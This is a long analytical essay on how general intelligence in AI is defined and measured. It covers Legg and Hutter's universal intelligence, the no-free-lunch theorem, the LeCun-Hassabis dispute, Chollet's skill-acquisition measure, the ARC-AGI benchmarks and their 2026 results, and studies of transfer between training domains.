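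In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the problem was worse than this, because the choice of language can give even AIXI a score near zero. They constructed an environment that gives no reward, ever, to an agent that starts with AIXI's first action, and full reward forever to an agent that starts with any other. They then chose a language in which this environment gets nearly all the weight. If it gets 99.9%, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for any program a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some language brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. They therefore considered the measure "entirely subjective", although the 2007 paper had listed objectivity among the measure's strengths.

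These languages are unnatural, as Leike and Hutter agree. The obvious rule for excluding them is to allow only languages that are simple to describe, but somebody has to choose the language for that description too.

Even if everyone agreed on a language, nobody could calculate the scores, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. A computer can keep finding shorter descriptions, but to confirm that one is the shortest, it would have to know what every shorter program does, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and concede that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

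Another objection concerns the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. This seems right. The razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and it does not follow that simple environments matter more. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe than another gets about 10<sup>30</sup> times less weight, and almost everything people want AI to do, from running a hospital to proving theorems, needs a long description.

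### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

A well-known result in mathematics may seem to make general intelligence impossible. Suppose a learner knows the correct answers to three yes-or-no questions and has to predict the answer to a fourth. If every combination of answers is equally likely, the fourth answer is "yes" in exactly half of the combinations that fit the first three, so no method of prediction can do better than tossing a coin.

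The no-free-lunch theorem for learning generalises this example. If every possible relationship between questions and answers is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same expected error on questions outside their training examples. David Wolpert and William Macready published a counterpart for search problems in 1997. All search methods that never check the same option twice perform equally well on average, when every possible problem on a finite set of options is given equal weight.

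The important assumption is that all the possibilities count equally. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations, so there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> possible rules for answering "yes" or "no" to each combination, a number with 309 digits. Fewer than one in 16 million of these rules have a description shorter than 1,000 bits. Most are close to random lists of answers, with no pattern to learn.

The theorem implies that no learner can beat chance without some assumptions about the world, and that assumptions which help in one possible world will hurt in another. It still allows some learners to do better than others in the actual world, where grammar, weather and falling objects follow regular patterns. It also doesn't favour specialists, because if all possible rules were equally likely, a specialist would do no better than chance on new cases either. Legg and Hutter correctly answer the objection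 by pointing out that their own weights are unequal.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about whether intelligence can be general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* discusses a talk he gave in Paris that February, in which he called AGI a misnomer. He argued that people are highly specialised and that their apparent generality is "simply an illusion". His main example was chess, at which he said "we suck" because people cannot remember enough positions to search through the possible moves as a computer does.

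Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter define it, covers performance in every computable environment. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it is learning. He considers a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, meaning that they resemble the idealised computer that can run any program. He found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, as well as science and the 747.

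Hassabis is right to distinguish "general" from "universal". A general hospital, for example, does not treat every illness. LeCun also confuses performance with breadth in his chess example. Losing to a computer shows a limit on how well people play chess, but they can still learn it, along with Portuguese, plumbing and organic chemistry.

The appeal to Turing machines is less convincing. The chess engine's laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, but that does not make it general. Learning is harder than running a program, and no program can learn everything computable. For any program that always predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, a second program can run the first and output the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong. This case is artificial and would not matter in practice, but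 it means Hassabis's criterion is too strong if taken literally. The variety of things people have learned and invented with limited time and memory is better evidence for his side.

The two men disagreed more about the word "general" than about the AI systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos a month later, both said the large language models of the day were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it.

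### The case for specialised AI

LeCun and three co-authors then set out the argument at length. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want the field to give up generality as a goal. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People are good only at the kinds of task that mattered for their survival, so human intelligence is not general.
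2. A definition of AGI that uses humans as its standard therefore contradicts itself.
3. A definition that covers every computable task is not feasible, because no finite system could meet it.
4. AI does not have to be general to be extremely useful.
5. With limited resources, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do them better than one that also has to do many others.

They conclude that researchers should aim instead for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", or SAI. An SAI system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how fast the system learns new tasks.

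The claim that people are specialised is partly true. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is weak by the standards of ordinary chess software, and that some animals navigate by echo far better than people can. In reply to Hassabis, they argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is correct, but the same is true of every machine that anyone could build, and nearly all the problems people can't handle are patternless ones like the random lists above. The argument shows that people are not universal, which Hassabis had already granted.

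It follows that human-based definitions are not contradictory either. Goldfeder and colleagues say that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, among others, is contradictory because matching a well-educated adult is not "truly" general. Their objection depends on reading "general" as "universal". They do make a good practical point that a definition limited to human abilities does not count valuable things people can't do.

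Their case that universal competence is impossible rests partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which does not support it for a world with structure. They also argue that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But tasks often share a solution. A child who learns long addition can do any of infinitely many sums without learning each one separately.

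They are also too quick to reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unfeasible. The formula scores agents on a scale, and an agent can score well without excelling everywhere. Leike and Hutter proved, for a closely related version of the measure, that programs a computer can run come arbitrarily close to the maximum score. One such program stores AIXI's early moves in an absurdly large table. The better reasons for rejecting the formula are that nobody can compute it and that its results depend on the choice of programming language.

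AI can clearly be useful without being general, as with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It is less clear whether specialists generally beat generalists, and much of the practical conclusion depends on this. Goldfeder and colleagues draw on ecology, where a species suited to many habitats is rarely the best adapted to any one of them, and on machine learning, where training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse at each. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry would match a specialist at either task.

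They acknowledge, however, that training on several tasks can also help when the tasks have a common structure. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems came from a general-purpose model, so breadth is at least compatible with very high performance. Their answer to such cases is that successful general models specialise internally by sending different requests to different parts of the network. That may be so, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because a general model's success then counts as evidence for specialisation. Internal specialisation also matters little to the user, who still has one system that does many things. LeCun himself seems to see room for more breadth. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, he describes today's protein models as specialised and sees hope for more generic ones.

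SAI is itself a broad goal. A system that could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and at useful tasks beyond those, would satisfy many definitions of AGI and exceed some of them. The main difference is that SAI requires a system to be able to learn each task, not to have mastered them all already. Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to that of François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, but they object to his calling intelligence general and to his use of humans as the benchmark. They leave "utility" undefined and suggest economic value or social agreement as possibilities, either of which would bring human interests back into the definition. Measuring the speed of learning also requires a list of tasks to average over, since a system may learn chess quickly and laundry slowly.

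### General relative to what?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, formalizes this dependence by treating "AGI" as a relation between an agent and four other things: a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. To count as broad, an agent must reach a set score with a set probability on a task drawn at random from the distribution. Majumdar adds eight more requirements, including learning, robustness and keeping to constraints.

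His central theorem is that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof takes one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly. The agent passes if only the first task ever comes up and fails if only the second does. The argument is valid for breadth, but it relies on distributions that nobody would use to test generality, and the same reasoning would make Deep Blue broad relative to a world that contains only chess.

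With more reasonable distributions, the effect can be much smaller, as it was when memory storage counted double in GPT-5's AGI Score. Majumdar also says that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy an agent's generality, but he proves this only for changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows a 5% failure rate, a system that never fails will still meet it after 3% of its tasks are replaced by tasks it cannot do. Only a system already close to the limit is as fragile as he suggests.

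The basic point holds despite these objections. Nobody can measure breadth without deciding what to include and how much weight to give it. Legg and Hutter's weights amount to a distribution over tasks, and choosing a programming language means choosing that distribution. Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar choice when they gave ten human abilities 10% each.

Majumdar goes further and calls AGI timelines "category errors", arguing that there is no absolute threshold for a system to cross. This objection applies to predictions that don't specify the tasks. A prediction that some system will score 95% on a published list of tasks by 2030, with the task weights and resources fixed in advance, can be right or wrong. Although human abilities have no special status in mathematics, they are a reasonable basis for such a list because people can test them and have reasons to care about the results.

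## General intelligence as efficient learning of new skills

Publishing a list of tasks in advance lets anyone check a prediction about AI, but it also lets developers train a model on similar tasks until it passes. The model's score is then a poor guide to how well it would do on other tasks. Some researchers therefore define intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. The best-known version of this definition comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He treats a skill, such as playing chess, as a product of intelligence, and intelligence itself as the ability to acquire new skills from little prior knowledge and experience.

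### Buying skill

Chollet argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill without making it more intelligent. They can write their own knowledge into the program, as the programmers of Deep Blue did, or supply more training data.

His example is a program that stores a huge table of situations from a video game, with a good move for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its move. Developers can run the game as often as they like, so they can fill the table until the program plays superbly. It will still fail in any situation unlike those in the table, and adding more entries from the same game will not help it play another game.

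The AI system OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and probably could have learned many other things instead. A chess program may have got its skill from its programmers. Chollet compares such a program to the paper on which someone has written a proof. This also explains why people tend to stop saying a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it. AI researchers often complain that this is moving the goalposts, but Chollet thinks they are crediting the machine with the intelligence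 of the people who built it.

Chollet does not object to producing skill with built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data when that skill is the only goal, as with a chess program. The method fails when a system has to deal with situations its makers did not foresee.

### Grades of generalisation

Generalisation is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet distinguishes several grades:

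- **None.** A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation never meets anything uncertain.
- **Local generalisation, or robustness.** A system handles new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen before.
- **Broad generalisation, or flexibility.** A system copes with a wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not have foreseen. A robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would qualify.
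- **Extreme generalisation.** A system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. In 2019, people and perhaps some other animals were the only examples.

Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation across the range of tasks that people can encounter. Like Hassabis, he distinguishes this from universality, which he does not consider a reasonable goal for AI.

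He also defines "developer-aware generalisation", which requires a task to be new to both the program and its developer. A developer who has seen a puzzle may have built in the answer, even if the program has never encountered it. Under this rule, a test should use tasks that developers have not seen and leave out abilities that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing. Hendrycks and colleagues include reading and writing in their list because they wanted to measure what a system can do, regardless of how it gained the ability.

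### Chollet's formula

The formal definition covers a chosen set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. With slightly simplified notation, a system's intelligence is the average over all tasks *T* in the scope of:

*w*<sub>*T*</sub> × *θ*<sub>*T*</sub> × Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *p*<sub>*C*</sub> × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

- *w*<sub>*T*</sub> is the value someone places on the task, and *θ*<sub>*T*</sub> is the level of skill the system has to reach.
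- *C* is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and *p*<sub>*C*</sub> is its probability.
- *GD* is the generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is the share of the full solution that is missing from the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contained before training.
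- *E* stands for experience, the amount of useful information that training offered, as a multiple of the information in the solution. Information counts again each time the system fails to absorb it, so *E* can be far above 1.

Suppose two systems learn to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones in photographs. One needs 10 photographs to reach 95% accuracy and the other needs 1,000,000, but both would then get the same score on a test of skill.

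Some invented numbers show how the formula gives different scores to two systems with the same skill. Ten photographs leave out most kinds of mushroom, so the fast learner had to work out a lot for itself, and its *GD* might be 0.8. A million photographs include nearly every kind, so the slow learner's *GD* might be only 0.1. *P* might be 0.1 for both. If the fast learner absorbed everything at once, its *E* is 0.9. The slow learner had to see the same information many times, so its *E* might be 99.9. Without the weights, the fast learner scores 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.8 and the slow learner scores 0.1 / (0.1 + 99.9) = 0.001.

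Counting photographs alone could mislead, because the fast learner might have already studied millions of pictures of other plants. The formula therefore adds *P* to *E*.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) paraphrases the definition as the speed of skill acquisition divided by experience, knowledge and built-in structure. "Speed" is slightly imprecise because the formula has no term for time or computing power, so a system that takes a year to learn a skill from ten photographs scores the same as one that learns it from them in a second.

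Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on the length of the shortest program, so nobody can calculate a real system's score. Somebody also has to choose the tasks and their weights. Chollet accepts this, and calls the value of one scope of tasks over another "entirely subjective".

People may also mean more by intelligence than efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. This doubt seems reasonable, because a doctor who can no longer learn but still diagnoses difficult cases well has lost something important, yet few people would call her diagnoses unintelligent. Chollet's definition is more useful for predicting how a system will do on tasks nobody has thought of yet.

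### Learning with limited resources

Pei Wang has defined intelligence along similar lines since the 1990s, but he puts more emphasis on scarcity. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he describes intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, an intelligent system has finite processing power, must respond in real time, and must accept unexpected tasks. It learns from experience because it never knows enough to be sure of the answer.

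Wang's definition excludes AIXI, which has the highest possible universal intelligence, because AIXI needs unlimited computing power and so never has to cope with limited resources. It also excludes a program that sorts lists by a proven method, however useful, because the program already has all the knowledge it needs. Wang's definition includes limits on time and computing power, which Chollet's formula omits, but Wang offers no comparable way to calculate a score.

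In a 2025 overview of AGI research, Michael Timothy Bennett also defines intelligence as adaptation, with an emphasis on needing little data and energy. He describes AGI as an "artificial scientist", a machine that could investigate the world for itself. This is a more demanding standard than learning from a few labelled examples that someone else has picked, because a scientist has to decide what to find out, choose an experiment and change her mind when the result is not what she expected.

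### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula, so he published a set of puzzles with it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format, in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in enclosed shapes. The player has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

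The puzzles are designed to control each part of the formula. Each has its own rule, so solving one should not be practice for another. Each also comes with only a handful of examples, which limits experience. The puzzles rely only on "core knowledge" that nearly all children have by about age four, such as the idea that objects persist and can be inside or outside one another. This restriction is meant to make comparisons between people and machines fair.

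Language models made very slow progress on ARC-AGI-1 at first. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), gave scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem in text before answering, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules, which take people about 300 seconds to work out, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The winner of that year's contest, where programs run with limited computing power and no internet access, scored 24%. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro with an added harness that repeatedly checked and revised its answers.

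Some of this progress probably came from practice. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, but they could not say how much this had helped or whether it was deliberate. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions, so keeping the test puzzles secret no longer guarantees that they are unfamiliar to the model.

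### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each has a four-character code, such as "ls20", instead of a title, which might give away the goal.

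The levels of a game get harder and build on one another, so a player who passes the first level by luck usually gets stuck later. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a player can think without adding to the count.

For each level, the score compares the number of actions a human baseline needed, *h*, with the number the AI needed, *a*, and squares the result:

level score = (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

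If people need 20 actions to complete a level and the AI needs 40, it scores (20/40)<sup>2</sup> = 25%. With 100 actions, it scores 4%. On the official leaderboard, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people, so it earns either at least 4% for a level or nothing. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise systems that try everything until something works. A small neural network that took this approach, mostly learning which actions changed the screen, won a preview contest in 2025 with 12.58%.

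Later levels have more weight. In a game with six levels, the weights are 1 to 6, which add up to 21. A model that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or about 29%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

### Which people set the baseline?

ARC Prize tested the games on more than 450 members of the public in San Francisco, usually about ten per game. Participants received around $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished, and could attempt each game only once. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished it.

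Sources differ on the baseline because ARC Prize changed it. At launch, *h* was the action count of the second-best player on each level. On April 14, 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that it would become the median. The old baseline rewarded luck, because in at least one level players had to guess at an early choice that determined whether the shortest route stayed available. The same update raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so a very efficient result on one level can make up for a poor result on another, but the total for a game still cannot exceed 100%. The formula in the technical paper squares a ratio of up to 1.15, which would allow 132%, but both documents give the level limit as 115%.

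The median is calculated only from people who completed the level, which matters because many did not finish. ARC Prize's slogan at launch was that humans score 100%, meaning that at least two people had beaten each game. By its own figures, 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games (42%) were complete solutions. Only two of twelve people finished the game sp80. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, and ARC Prize made the private ones harder.

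The LessWrong user momom2 accuses ARC Prize of something close to "p-hacking", or adjusting a method until it gives the desired result. momom2 argues that the scoring guarantees that people do well and makes the test nearly a binary measure of whether an AI matches the best human. The complaint about the slogan is fair, since an AI that scored 50% would have done about as well as an ordinary person. But the rest of the criticism goes too far, because under the median baseline an AI does not have to match the best human, and one that needs 41% more actions than the baseline still earns half the points.

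### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings to find out why newer models did no better. The models often noticed what a key did but failed to work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw early on that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but never combined these facts into a plan to copy the target picture. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions on the wrong rules. Sometimes they won a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus 4.7 completed the opening level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, and this mistake ruined its attempt at the next level.

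Scores then rose very quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's own memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

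The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that ARC Prize released on December 4. After GPT-5.6 Sol and before GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, about four times the previous record, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's 38.3% is higher, but it came from the easier public games, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% even with the standard harness.

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score also reflected its efficiency. ARC Prize reports that, at its highest effort setting and with OpenAI's memory settings, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected AI to keep wasting actions even after it learned to finish the games. GPT-6 Astra kept its notes in its own algebraic shorthand,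 writing "extend8 to3", for example, for lengthening a particular mechanism.

The contests for open-source systems, which have to run offline on modest hardware, also produced large gains. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier, and three other teams passed the 85% target. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics processor. Its agents tested their ideas about a game with short series of actions, and recorded confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files. The test games did not change the underlying model's parameters, so everything the system learned about a game was in its files and current input.

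This looks a little like the work of Bennett's artificial scientist, except that the game's designer has already decided what there is to discover. Wang's definition fits less well, because a model has no time limit for thinking between moves.

### Does the harness's memory belong to the system?

In March, ARC Prize excluded special harnesses from its official leaderboard. It argued that a harness can contain human intelligence, such as strategies from someone who has studied the games, and that a future AGI should not need such help. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes an experiment in which outside researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. On a version of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

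ARC Prize concluded that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. The example only half supports this, because the Duke harness worked on TR87 and failed on another game, and neither was one of the three games.

OpenAI raised a more basic objection in July. The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool use the same settings. The model's score on the public games nearly tripled, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

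Forgetting may therefore explain some of the failures that ARC Prize had found in May, because a model can't easily stick to a theory about a game after losing the reasoning that led to it. But it does not explain why a model would mistake a new game for Breakout.

Chollet conceded the main point. The Decoder quotes him as accepting general-purpose settings that "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are available to every customer, if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes two scores, one with the standard harness, which tests every model under the same conditions, and one with the memory features the developer built for the model. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness.

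OpenAI has the stronger case if the aim is to compare AI with people. The human testers had no notepads, but they could remember their earlier thinking from one move to the next. Chollet's own distinction also suggests that it is reasonable to treat a memory as part of the system if it works the same way for a game, a tax return or a computer program, because such a memory contains no knowledge of the games. A harness built by someone who has studied the games adds that person's knowledge, which counts as a prior. Frieder's system is in between, since its agents discovered the rules of each game themselves but followed a procedure that people had designed for games of this kind.

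The standard score is still informative. At the same effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one kind of memory and 54.8% with another. It may be a fast learner, but it is poor at deciding what to write down for itself. The better memory settings do not provide long-term memory either, because they preserve what the model has learned only within a game.

### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

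GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on nearly every level, but ARC Prize does not call it AGI. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can learn, while the games have a narrow format, with fixed rules, a definite goal, and actions that always have the same effect in the same situation. Most of what people learn to do, such as managing a team or raising a child, has none of these properties. A low score is good evidence that a system is not AGI in ARC Prize's sense, because the system has failed at something people can do, but a full score does not show that a system is AGI.

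Another reason for caution is that the ARC-AGI-3 score measures experience within the game but, unlike Chollet's formula, ignores the priors a model brings to it. The games are limited to core knowledge, so a player needs very little prior knowledge, but a model may still have a great deal. Outsiders cannot check how many similar games a model practised on in training.

Some researchers have tried to measure learning with almost no priors. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, starts from random numbers and learns from one puzzle at a time. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles, and argues that the benchmark is still unsolved as a test of learning from little data. In the 2026 contest, a larger model, with 76 million parameters and also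 trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. These scores are far below the leading models', but they may better reflect what Chollet set out to measure in 2019.

Efficiency also depends on which resource is counted. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people, but its best run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. High cost is a weaker objection than the one about priors because computing is getting cheaper very quickly.

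Under a different test that Chollet has proposed, AGI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. By this standard, no single benchmark could prove that a system is AGI, because the evidence would have to come from many people looking for such tasks and failing to find any. ARC Prize is already working on a successor benchmark, ARC-AGI-4.

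## Transfer between domains

Transfer is the effect of learning one task or domain on performance in another. Someone who has learned Spanish, for example, will find Portuguese easier to learn. Some definitions, such as Wang and Goertzel's, treat transfer as the defining feature of general intelligence. ARC-AGI measures how quickly a system picks up a new task, but not whether learning that task improves its performance on others.

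### How to measure transfer

To measure transfer from task A to task B, a researcher needs two similar learners, only one of whom has trained on A. Both then get the same training on B:

transfer from A to B = (score on B after training on A and then B) − (score on B after training on B alone)

Suppose one group of beginners takes piano lessons for a year and a similar group does not. Both groups then take ten organ lessons and the same exam. If the pianists average 80% and the others 50%, the transfer is +30 points. Transfer is negative when earlier training makes the new task harder, as it may for a driver who moves from France to Britain. Near transfer is between closely related tasks, such as playing the piano and the organ, while far transfer is between tasks with little in common, such as playing the piano and doing algebra. No scale of distance between tasks is agreed on, so these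 labels depend partly on judgement.

Many AI studies take a shortcut when measuring transfer from domain A to domain B, testing a model on B before and after it trains on A, without any training on B. This misses cases where training on A doesn't improve the model's score on B but makes B quicker to learn.

Transfer would distinguish a general system from the switchboard of a thousand specialists described earlier, even if both had the same breadth. Adding a Spanish specialist to the switchboard would not improve its Portuguese. AlphaZero had the same limitation, since learning chess did not help it learn Go.

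The test is hard to run on a leading language model. It requires a copy of the model that was never trained on A, but material about most subjects is scattered across the internet, and retraining a large model without it would be extremely expensive. Task B also has to be unfamiliar to the model. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research group Epoch AI, suggests testing models on something unusual but says that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data. Researchers therefore mostly train an existing small model further in one domain and see what else changes.

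### Extra practice in one domain

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple version of this experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with about four billion parameters. The researchers trained it separately on 5,000 problems from each of four domains: mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The logic problems involved knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and an algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely in future. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training added to the model's scores.

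| Practice in | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Practice on knights-and-knaves riddles improved the model's mathematics almost as much as practice on mathematics did. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining, the model's original training on a huge body of text, had already included a great deal of mathematics, and that practice in other domains could bring this knowledge out. They think logic and puzzles gained little from other domains because pretraining had covered them less. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of training environments, gives much the same explanation for the strong transfer it finds in mathematics, code and science.

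The gains in science are probably less impressive than they look. The science test, GPQA, offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model started at 8% to 11%, which suggests it often failed to give a usable answer. It scored 20% after practice in mathematics and 22% after practice in logic, both still worse than guessing. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish with an answer in the right form.

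Yang and colleagues also trained the model on two domains in sequence and found negative transfer. The model scored 38.3% on GPQA after practising science alone, but further practice in mathematics cut this to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. When it practised mathematics before science, it reached 40.8%. Mixing domains avoided much of the decline. A model that practised mathematics, science and logic together scored 95.4% in logic, compared with 88.1% after practising logic alone.

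### Learning by trial or by imitation

The training method matters too. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that many of those that did well in mathematics had not improved elsewhere. They then trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions, one with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised fine-tuning, which here meant imitating correct solutions written by a larger model.

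| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Answering questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both made the model much better at mathematics and planning, but imitation damaged several other abilities. Huan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning changes a model less, because it builds on answers the model already produces. Imitation shifted the probabilities the model gave to possible next words much further from the original model's than reinforcement learning did, which supports their argument.

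They also calculated a "Transferability Index", which divides the average relative gain in a group of tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. The version trained by reinforcement learning has an index of 29% for tests that need little reasoning, which suggests substantial transfer. But the same increase in score counts as a larger relative gain when the starting score is low. CoQA's rise from 10.0% to 28.2% counts as a gain of 182%, and without that test the index would be about 5%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics therefore did little harm to these other abilities, but it may not have helped them much either.

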